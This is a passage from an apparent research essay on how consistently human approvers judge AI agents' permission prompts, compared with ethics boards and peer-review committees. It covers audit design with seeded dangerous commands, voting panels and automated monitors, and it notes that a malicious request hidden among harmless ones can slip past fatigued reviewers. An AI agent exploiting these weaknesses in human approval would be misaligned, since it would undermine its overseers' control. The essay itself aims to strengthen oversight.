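Boards clearly disagree about contested protocols such as the WHEAT trial, but most of their work is less contentious. The board that Chlebowski studied approved about 92% of new protocols, and according to the National Academies its members were unanimous in 97% of cases. In a 1987 survey by Cleary, political science departments reported that boards had approved 159 of their projects unchanged and 22 after changes, and had rejected none. Like agent approvers, boards approve nearly everything.

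These records contain only one verdict per project. A conference offers better evidence on how often committees agree about an ordinary mix of cases. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The organisers randomly picked 10% of the submitted papers and sent each one to two separate committees, whose members did not know about the duplication. A committee normally had at least three reviewers and a chair who led their discussion and recommended a verdict. Authors could reply to the reviews.

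The two committees agreed on 77% of the 882 papers analysed and gave opposite verdicts on the other 203. Each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. Two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would have agreed on 65%, so kappa is about 0.34. The agreements include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, agreement is 73% and kappa is 0.31, but these figures probably understate agreement, because authors tend to withdraw papers that both committees would have rejected.

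Committees therefore agreed noticeably more often on a random sample than the WHEAT boards did on one contested protocol, but not much more often than they would have by chance. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts even though each was unanimous, so the 97% unanimity on Chlebowski's board is no evidence that another board would have decided the same way.

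Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, which is closer to what an approver does. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. If those counts cover the same 882 papers, the committees agreed about 96% of the time on whether to raise a flag, with a kappa of about 0.11. Each set flagged about 2.5% of papers, which is close to the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse. Approvers could easily show the same pattern, agreeing on nearly all actions but rarely on which ones to stop.

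A conference is an imperfect comparison because it chooses the best papers for a limited programme, whereas an approver has no quota. When chairs of committees that had disagreed read each other's reviews, they called the paper borderline in 48% of their responses. Some authors answered only the more favourable set of reviews, which may have increased the disagreement between the two verdicts.

### Deciding as a group or alone

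A group can be more consistent than its members, depending on how it decides. About two-thirds of Yan's participants refused each of the six overreach actions other than the call to the airport. If everyone had the same 68% chance of refusing, two people would agree 56% of the time. Panels of five that decided by majority, with each member voting independently, would refuse 80% of the time, and two such panels would agree 68% of the time. For actions like these, people deciding alone would agree less often than panels and be correct less often by the task standard.

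The result is different for dangers that most people overlook. Suppose five people review each of Anthropic's dangerous commands, and each has the testers' 13.6% chance of refusing it:

| Who decides | Catch rate | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 14% | 77% |
| Five people, by majority vote without discussion | 2% | 96% |
| Five people, if one who sees the danger always convinces the others | 52% | 50% |

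A board that discusses such commands would catch almost four times as many as approvers working alone. Agreement would be lower, though, and close to its minimum.

Real discussions improve reliability less than the last row assumes. At NeurIPS, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. Beygelzimer and colleagues also cite a 2012 study of medical grant proposals in which panel discussion did not make the reviews more reliable.

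*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested discussion more directly. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in two separate pairs and revised their scores. Discussion did not increase agreement between the pairs. Researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, when chance alone would give 50%.

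Agreement rose from 59% to 68% among judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. There were 76 comparisons before and 65 after, so a rise of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Agreement among experts on clear cases

The same work's headline figure, that experienced researchers matched the expert labels 77% of the time, applies to a much more selective set of judgments. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals for which one researcher had strong confidence and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They then compared that researcher's preference with scores from researchers in the other discussion pair, and 85 of the pairs could be compared without a tie.

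The 77% measures agreement between experts, with no independent standard for which proposal was better. Treating the 85 pairs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 86%, but the true uncertainty is larger because some proposals appear in several pairs. Corrected for the 50% agreement expected by chance, 77% corresponds to about 0.54.

These researchers agreed fairly well when one of them saw a large difference in quality between proposals, but hardly at all across the full range. An approver can't set aside the unclear cases, because the agent is waiting for an answer to each one.

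### Questions and time

The researchers' written replies to the WHEAT boards had a median length of 941 words, and one was 5,227 words long. Such replies should make verdicts more accurate, but the boards agreed less once they had them. Approvers who can't ask questions will probably be wrong more often, but they could agree with each other either more or less often.

More information in the prompt seems to help approvers both catch unsafe requests and agree with each other. With the fuller prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, approvers caught 67% of unsafe requests, up from 45%. If all the unsafe requests were equally difficult, agreement on them would have risen from about 50% to 56%.

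Approvers who lack time should be correct less often, especially when a danger takes thought to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent 62% of the task without typing when they fixed a silent defect, and 43% when they missed one. They presumably spent some of those pauses reading or thinking. Lack of time should increase agreement if people who run out of it all approve by default, and reduce agreement if they guess.

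Extra time can't settle every disagreement. In Baig and colleagues' study, the participating researchers had about six minutes per proposal before any discussion, 45 times as long as Yan's participants had per action, and they still disagreed. An AI model used transcripts to classify the causes of their disagreements. About a third came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing earlier work, which more care or better information might have fixed. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what mattered.

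### Many requests, mostly harmless

Anthropic writes that permission prompts can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, whereas Chlebowski's ethics board received 168 new protocols in a year. A heavy load should make approvers less accurate, but it can also make them more consistent, as it apparently did with Anthropic's testers late in their sessions.

When most requests are harmless, approvers agree with each other more often and get a larger share of verdicts right, but they may also become less alert to the harmful requests.

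Worse conditions therefore don't reliably lower agreement, since haste, fatigue and a habit of saying yes can all make approvers' decisions more alike. The claim about mistakes is stronger, at least for dangerous actions. Even so, board disagreement would have predicted the testers' errors poorly, since the testers disagreed less often than the WHEAT boards and 86% of them were wrong.

The American boards that approved flawed designs or incomplete consent forms are a better warning of that kind of failure, because many of them made the same mistake.

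### Why boards set no upper limit

Approvers may also agree more often than boards because many of their decisions are simpler. An approver deciding whether an agent can list the files in a folder has perhaps one question to consider, while a board has to judge recruitment, risks, consent, data protection and much else before it can approve a trial. Trace and Kolstoe counted 130 themes in fifteen boards' comments on a single protocol.

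Suppose reviewers have a 5% chance of objecting on any one question, independently of each other, and refuse if they object to anything. On a request that raises one question, two reviewers agree 90.5% of the time. On a protocol that raises 20, each approves with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and two of them agree only 54% of the time. The reviewers are equally careful in both cases. (Real boards can ask for changes instead of refusing, which prevents many small objections from becoming opposite verdicts.)

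People can agree closely on what an agent's tools do. In a separate part of Yan's study, three annotators labelled 120 tools by the kind of action each could take, such as deleting, sending or spending, and by whether it handled sensitive data or affected anyone besides the user. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, but chance-corrected agreement was still 0.88 to 0.89, far higher than any found among ethics boards. However, the annotators judged only what the tools could do. Yan's participants still disagreed about whether to allow actions after reading plain descriptions of them.

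A small decision can still be complex. The merged code changes in METR's sample averaged about 17 lines, and maintainers refused 32% of those they reviewed. Boards are probably most informative about approvers who judge plans, since a plan also combines many choices and a reviewer can object to any of them. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. If every plan had the same chance of rejection, two users judging the same plan would agree 52% of the time. They would agree more often if some plans were clearly worse than others, but nobody has published verdicts from several users on the same plan.

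### An estimate by type of action

Yan's users, Anthropic's testers, the NeurIPS committees and the researchers with their selected pairs all agreed about 77% of the time, although they judged very different items and the testers were far less accurate than the users. A single forecast for approvers would be just as hard to interpret, so it is better to estimate agreement separately for different types of action:

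| Type of action | Likely agreement | Plausible range | Likely share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine: clearly part of the task and easy to undo | 95% | 89% to 99% | 94% or more |
| Contested: reasonable people differ on whether the agent should do it | 60% | 50% to 75% | 50% to 80%, if there is a right answer |
| Rare but dangerous | No useful single figure | 50% to 90% | 5% to 67% |

These ranges are judgements based on a few studies, and are not confidence intervals.

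The routine estimate relies mainly on Claude Code users' 97% approval rate. If two users each approve 97% of prompts, they should agree on at least 94%, or more if they tend to refuse the same ones. The lower end of the range comes from Yan's participants, who approved 94% of required actions, which implies they agree on at least 89%. Some of this agreement may come from people who don't read the prompts.

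The estimate for contested actions is based on the WHEAT boards (59% agreement) and on Yan's six overreach actions other than the airport call, where agreement averaged 55%. The three British boards that judged 18 applications agreed between 61% and 74% of the time, which supports a somewhat higher upper end. If agreement is 60%, on average no more than 80% of verdicts can be right. The estimate is for approvers without a clear company policy, which could move many contested actions into the routine group.

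The range for dangerous actions is too wide to be much of a forecast. The 5% catch rate comes from testers who had already answered at least 50 prompts, and the 67% from volunteers who had a detailed prompt and saw an unsafe request half the time. The testers' overall rate of 14% is the closest available figure for ordinary users who aren't expecting anything dangerous. Agreement near 90% could come from a catch rate of either 5% or 95%, so high agreement alone doesn't show that people catch dangerous actions.

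### What the overall figure hides

Suppose 95% of an organisation's requests are routine and approvers agree on 95% of those, while the other 5% are contested and approvers agree on 59%. Overall agreement is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.59 = 0.932

or about 93%. A manager who saw only this number would have no idea that approvers disagree on about two in five contested requests. If they split evenly on every contested request, overall agreement would still be about 93%. If they agreed on all of them, it would be 95%.

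Two approvers would be expected to disagree on 68 out of 1,000 requests. About 20 of these disagreements would be among the 50 contested requests, so 5% of the requests would account for about 30% of the disagreements.

The number of decisions also matters. An approver who answers 100 such prompts a day would make about seven decisions a day that a randomly chosen colleague would have made differently, or about 70 in ten working days. A board that reviews 168 protocols a year would make about 69 in the whole year, even if every protocol were as contested as WHEAT.

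How approvers handle dangerous requests would be even harder to see in the overall agreement rate. If a command to delete a customer database replaced one in every 1,000 routine requests, the rate would change by less than 0.05 percentage points, whether all, half or none of the approvers refused the command.

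## How to measure and improve agreement among approvers

A company has to run an audit to learn how its approvers handle contested or dangerous requests. In the audit, several people judge the same requests, for which someone has already decided the correct verdicts. The company's ordinary records aren't enough because they contain only one verdict per request and don't show whether it was correct.

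### An audit procedure

The steps below combine methods from the studies of ethics boards and of approvers:

1. Write down what approvers have to decide and on whose behalf, and name the person who settles the right answer. "Allow only what the task needs" is a different test from "allow whatever you would be happy with".
2. Collect routine, contested and dangerous requests separately, because a random sample of real requests would contain almost no dangerous ones.
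3. Show each request to several approvers, who judge it alone.
4. Show some of the contested requests to the same people again a few weeks later.
5. Mix the dangerous requests into ordinary work as seeded items. Use harmless copies, so that nothing happens if an approver allows one.
6. Ask approvers how likely they are to be right, as a percentage. The question must also follow some ordinary prompts, or it will give the tests away.
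7. Calculate agreement, catch rate, false refusal rate and calibration for each type of request.

When auditors write a dangerous command themselves, they already know it should be rejected. For requests from the company's own history, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that someone first judge them with enough time and resources. Comparing those verdicts with the ones approvers give under a normal workload shows which known failures get through. If the people who own the policy can't agree on a request even with plenty of time, the company needs to settle its policy before using that request to test approvers.

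Other kinds of review have long used seeded items. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal planted nine major errors in published trials and asked 607 peer reviewers to assess them. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 of the nine errors, or 29%. GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) reports undercover tests of American ethics boards that led the auditors to call the system vulnerable to unethical manipulation.

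The seeded items must be rare, because people miss more targets when targets are uncommon. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Reading a command differs from searching an image, and nobody has measured how strongly the effect applies to permission prompts. But if one real request in 1,000 is dangerous and the auditors seed one in 100, approvers will see dangerous requests 11 times as often as usual, and the audit may overestimate the share they normally catch.

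Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors of this kind canaries. They suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but they have not tested this. A single miss is weak evidence that someone's judgement has declined. An approver with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers would miss about six in seven even on an average day, and so would trigger these measures often. The idea works better for people who normally catch most planted errors.

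Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer can reuse to evaluate staff, and that people may start aiming for a good score. An approver whose bonus depends on seeded items can earn it by refusing more actions of every kind. This would raise the false refusal rate, so auditors have good reason to calculate that rate every time.

### How many trials an audit needs

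The number of seeded trials needed to estimate a catch rate *p* within a given margin, with 95% confidence, is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / margin²

For a catch rate of 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 trials. Halving the margin takes four times as many:

| Catch rate | Trials for ±10 points | Trials for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96 | 384 |
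| 10% or 90% | 35 | 138 |

Nobody knows the catch rate beforehand, so planning for 50% is safest. If the auditors seed one prompt in 100, 96 trials require 9,600 prompts. Eight approvers who each answer 60 prompts a day would finish them in 20 working days.

The formula assumes that all trials are independent, but 12 trials from the same person are not. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, then 96 trials from eight people are equivalent to only 96 / (1 + 11 × 0.1), or about 46, independent trials, and the margin grows to about 14 points. Spreading the same number of trials across more approvers would reduce the margin. The seeded commands should also vary, because showing the same command 96 times gives a good estimate of how people respond to that command but little information about how they respond to others.

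### An invented audit

Suppose a company has eight approvers, four product managers and four security engineers, who share a queue of requests from its agents. Over four weeks the auditors slip in copies of 40 routine, 20 contested and 12 dangerous requests, and all eight people judge each of them. The 12 dangerous requests give 96 seeded trials. This is how many items got each number of refusals:

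| Approvers who refused, out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine items | 30 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contested items | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Dangerous items | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eight people make 28 pairs, so the 20 contested requests give 560 comparisons. The two verdicts differ in 270 of them, so agreement is 52%. The head of security and the head of product have jointly ruled that approvers should refuse eight of the contested requests and allow the other 12.

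| | Routine | Contested | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 93% | 52% | 49% |
| Catch rate | – | 64% (41 of 64) | 38% (36 of 96) |
| False refusal rate | 4% (12 of 320) | 36% (35 of 96) | – |
| Share correct | 96% | 64% | 38% |
| Average confidence | 95% | 80% | 85% |
| Overconfidence | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The routine requests need no attention. Agreement on the other two types is similar and close to 43%, the lowest possible for eight people, but the causes differ.

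On the contested requests, the four managers refused 3, 4, 5 and 6 of the 20, and the four engineers refused 13, 14, 15 and 16. Across all 28 pairs of approvers, the number of refusals differs by an average of 6.4, or 32% of the 20 requests, so differences in strictness account for about two-thirds of the 48% disagreement. Changes in a person's own judgment from one occasion to the next matter much less. When the auditors showed each person ten of these requests again, 8 of the 80 answers (10%) changed. Fleiss's kappa is only 0.03 because the request itself hardly helps to predict the verdict, though knowing who judged it helps a great deal.

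The managers and the engineers were each right a little under two-thirds of the time, but they made different errors. The managers refused 34% of the requests they should have refused and 15% of those they should have approved. For the engineers, the figures were 94% and 58%. Both groups need a common rule, because telling the managers to copy the engineers would only replace one kind of error with another.

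The dangerous requests show a different pattern. Six of the 12 involved the customer database. The two engineers who maintain it refused 11 of the 12 copies of these requests they saw, while the other six approvers refused 4 of 36. This gap seems to reflect a difference in expertise. On the other six dangerous requests, the eight approvers together refused 21 of 48 copies (44%), with no clear difference between individuals.

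The auditors also randomized which seeded items each person saw early in the day and which they saw after 50 prompts. Approvers caught 19 of 48 early and 17 of 48 late. This difference isn't evidence of fatigue, but its margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so the audit could easily have missed a moderate decline.

Approvers were on average 87% confident when they caught a dangerous command and 84% confident when they missed one, so a rule to escalate when unsure would have stopped few of the misses. The audit is also too small to rank the approvers. Someone who caught four of 12 seeded items would have a confidence interval of 14% to 61% for their catch rate.

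### Written criteria and shared cases

When approvers differ in strictness, as the managers and engineers did, the obvious remedy is a written rule with worked examples. The company could have all eight approvers judge the same past requests separately, compare their verdicts, and then hear the official ruling. British boards make a similar comparison after a Shared Ethical Debate.

The most striking evidence that training helps comes from grant review. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch or not watch an 11-minute training video about the US National Institutes of Health's nine-point scale. The video explained each score, then presented short summaries of proposals, asked viewers to score them and showed the correct answers. Professors who watched it chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35%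 for the rest. The intraclass correlation between scores was 0.89 among those who watched the video and 0.61 among those who didn't. Experienced reviewers benefited as much as novices, although they had felt more familiar with the scale.

But the professors only matched four one-sentence descriptions, copied from the official definitions, to the right numbers. They didn't score actual proposals. The experiment shows that people can quickly learn what a scale means, which is only part of judging well. With just four items, the confidence intervals for the two correlations also overlap widely (0.32 to 0.96 without the video, and 0.71 to 0.99 with it). Sattler and colleagues call their result a probable best case.

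Training has helped less with people who review real work. In a randomised trial reported in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, reviewers who received a report on their own scoring agreed no more than those who received a general report. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 journal reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, though the trials varied a lot and the estimate was imprecise. In one of the journal trials, reviewers who used a self-taught package did spot more errors and reject more papers. According to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, that improvement did not appear to last, which suggests a company would have to repeat the training.

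Checklists may help more than lectures. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained junior reviewers using a structured online tool detected inadequate reporting of trials more accurately than journals' usual process did. The reviewers, training and tool all changed at once, so the study can't show which mattered. The evidence closest to an approver's work is still the small experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which researchers judging AI-written fixes agreed more when they used the same criteria.

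None of these studies trained people to answer permission prompts. A company that tries such training should measure both catch rate and false refusals before and after.

### Sending requests to people who understand them

In the invented company, the simplest improvement for database commands is to send them all to the two engineers who maintain the database. Those engineers caught 11 of 12 (92%, confidence interval 65% to 99%), while the other approvers caught 11%.

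Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of role assignment, which means ensuring that overseers have the expertise to evaluate what the AI produces. They also recommend role separation, so that nobody approves work they stand to benefit from. The two principles can conflict. The programmer who asked an agent to fix some tests wants the job finished, so under role separation they should not approve the work, but they may be the only person who knows what the job was for. A company that separates the roles has to pass that knowledge on to the approver, for instance by showing them the programmer's original instruction word for word.

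Indirect evidence supports routing requests by expertise. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced Python programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners. No published experiment seems to have compared requests routed to specialists with requests routed to whoever was free. Specialists are few, and sending them every difficult request may wear them out. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk, and tracking queue length, time per request and the catch rate on seeded errors. When the load exceeds the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

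### Fewer and fuller prompts

If an audit shows that approvers catch fewer dangers late in a session, the company can cut the number of approval prompts. A sandbox, a closed environment in which an agent can do little harm, makes many prompts unnecessary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. This works only if the sandbox's limits are correct.

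Approval history is a bad guide to which prompts a company can drop. Practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time, so a long run of approvals may reflect habit or deadlines instead of trust. It is safer to choose which prompts to drop based on what the action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

Little is known about how much it would help to send reviewers fewer prompts. In Turan's simulation, a reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system asked the reviewer about every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through. At the best setting, it asked about 64% of actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. An attacker who hid one malicious request among 50 harmless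 ones could get it approved 40% of the time if the system asked about most of them. These results depend on the assumed rate of fatigue, and the test set consisted mainly of risky and ambiguous actions, so 64% is not a suitable target for ordinary work.

In Yan's experiment, people who saw only ten of the 18 prompts allowed slightly more overreach than those who saw them all, and people who wrote rules in advance did even worse. These results don't support cutting prompts, but the test was weak because hardly anyone gets tired after 18 prompts.

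Fewer prompts would at least give approvers time to read more informative ones. Most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which the survey of agent security describes as giving the user the least information. The most detailed prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested quoted the user's original restriction, listed the exact action and stated its combined effect with earlier steps, for example that an attachment contained rows from a private file. It did not tell people whether the action broke the restriction.

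| | Short description | Full log of earlier steps | Combined effect stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| False refusal rate | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| Median time per decision | 16 seconds | 39 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Twenty people used each design. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Organising that information added about eight points after adjustment, but the interval ran from 20 points better to 4 points worse, so this further gain may not be real. Calibration improved along with accuracy, unlike in the studies where explanations or green ticks made people more confident in wrong answers. One reason may be that this prompt gave people evidence they could check and let them draw their own conclusions.

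The fullest prompt took twice as long to read as the short one, so an approver who went from 60 short prompts a day to 30 full ones would spend about the same total time reading them.

### Panels of approvers

A company could also ask several people about each dangerous request. Whether this helps depends on how many refusals it takes to stop the action. If each person catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, a majority of three refuses with probability

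3 × 0.136² × 0.864 + 0.136³ = 0.05

so the panel does worse than one person. If any member can stop the action, five people catch 52% (1 − 0.864⁵), but the same rule also multiplies false refusals. If each person wrongly refuses 6% of acceptable actions, as Yan's participants did, five people together refuse 1 − 0.94⁵, or 27%.

| Who can stop the action | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
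| One approver | 14% | 6% |
| A majority of three | 5% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 36% | 17% |
| Any one of five | 52% | 27% |

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A panel of five in which any member can veto a request would have to give 5,000 verdicts to review all 1,000. It would block about 266 acceptable actions and have a 52% chance of stopping the dangerous one. Such a panel makes no sense for ordinary requests but could for a few irreversible ones, such as deleting a company's backups.

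The 52% figure depends on the five people's errors being independent. If they overlook the same things, extra people add less. Suppose half the dangerous commands are fairly obvious, and each person catches 25% of those but only 2.2% of the rest. One approver still catches 13.6% overall, but the share caught by at least one of the five falls to 43%. If one command in seven is obvious to everybody and the others to nobody, five people catch no more than one person does.

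People may also check less carefully when they know someone else is checking. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites two aviation studies in which pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than people working alone. In studies of a simulated chemical plant, people working in pairs cross-checked the automation less than people working alone, and in one of these studies the pair together checked no more of its decisions than a single person did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that putting two people on the same search did not help them find rare targets. The pairs in these studies worked at the same time and often knew about each other. A company can reduce the problem by having panel members judge separately and not telling them how many others will see the request, though they will probably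 guess.

### An automated first check

Automated review is the most promising remedy for rare dangers that nearly everyone misses, because boredom does not affect it. On the same commands, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% and the company's testers refused 14%. No panel in the table comes close to 89%.

Attempts to make people better at spotting rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to slow down. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and giving people feedback, and it also raised false alarms. Inserted test cases do not seem to replace a second reader, because they did not improve sensitivity over double screening in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Seeded items are therefore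 better suited to measuring vigilance than to increasing it.

Hossain and colleagues also built an automatic monitor that records which files and data an agent used to produce each new file, and compares proposed actions with the user's restrictions. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its record has gaps, "unknown". The strictest setting blocks violations and unknowns. In tests, the monitor detected 89% of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%, but the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

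A first check can send only the doubtful requests to people. If 2 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and the check sends approvers 50 that include both, the dangerous share of what they see rises from 0.2% to 4%. Research on rare targets suggests this would help approvers notice the dangerous requests. But if the check blocks the obvious dangers itself, the ones left for approvers will be the hardest to recognise. The seeded items should then be equally hard to recognise, or the audit will overestimate how much approvers add to the first check.

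A company that sends every request through one classifier will also get very consistent decisions across its teams, but if the classifier wrongly approves a command for one team, it will wrongly approve it for all of them.

### One ethics board for many hospitals

American research regulators removed visible disagreement in a similar way when they required most federally funded studies at several institutions to use a single review board. The funding agency chooses the board or accepts one proposed by the lead institution, according to OHRP's *Single IRB Exception Determinations*. Exceptions apply where the law, including tribal law, requires more than one review, or where an agency decides that a single board is unsuitable. In *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), the Food and Drug Administration proposed a similar rule for the studies it regulates, and the law firm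 Ropes & Gray (2026) still lists such a rule as a possibility.

The rule was meant to make review faster and simpler, and it does spare researchers from running a trial with a different consent form in every hospital, but it doesn't make the verdict more likely to be right. Suppose the boards at a trial's 12 hospitals would split as the WHEAT boards did. If each board decides for its own hospital, the trial goes ahead at nine. If one board, chosen at random from the 12, decides for all of them, the trial has a 75% chance of going ahead at all 12 hospitals and a 25% chance of going ahead at none, which also averages nine. With a single board, hospitals no longer differ from one another within a study, but two similar studies can still get opposite answers, and if the board overlooks a flaw in the consent form, patients at every hospital sign the flawed form.

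Researchers have little evidence on whether moving from local to single-board review improved review. *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate* reports scarce data on the benefits, and *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research* found too little evidence to compare the quality or efficiency of the two systems. Even the gain in speed is uncertain, because many institutions were still struggling with the logistics, according to Green, Goodman and colleagues (2023) in *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* argues that researchers should choose a board partly for the quality of its decisions, but that the field has struggled to find a meaningful measure of that quality.

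GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) suggested measures including audits by other boards and mock protocols (the equivalent of seeded items). Health officials consulted experts on the options in 2023 and 2024. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented, although it noted that the officials had not put any new approach in place.

India still generally requires approval from the ethics board of each hospital in a trial. For *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, Noronha, Cherian and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers and 136 board members with experience of such trials how they would prefer reviews to be done. Only 21% of the researchers and 31% of the members wanted to keep separate reviews, but no alternative won a majority. Researchers most often chose a designated board (30%), where one hospital's board does the main review and the others consider local matters.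 Members most often chose joint review (32%), where representatives of all the boards meet and decide together. Fewer chose a national or regional board (22% of researchers and 16% of members).

Forty-two per cent of the researchers and 32% of the board members cited difficulty reconciling different boards' recommendations as a problem. Most thought that boards reviewing the same trial should communicate, but only 28% of researchers and 16% of members reported that boards did so. Joint review would require boards to communicate, though over half of each group expected disagreements at joint meetings to be hard to resolve.

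The survey records opinions, so it can't show which system makes better decisions. Of the people invited directly, about 12% replied, and those who did were probably more interested in ethics review than most. Eighty-nine per cent of the members thought new guidelines would improve boards' decisions, and 94% expected special training to help. The trials of reviewer training don't justify that much confidence.
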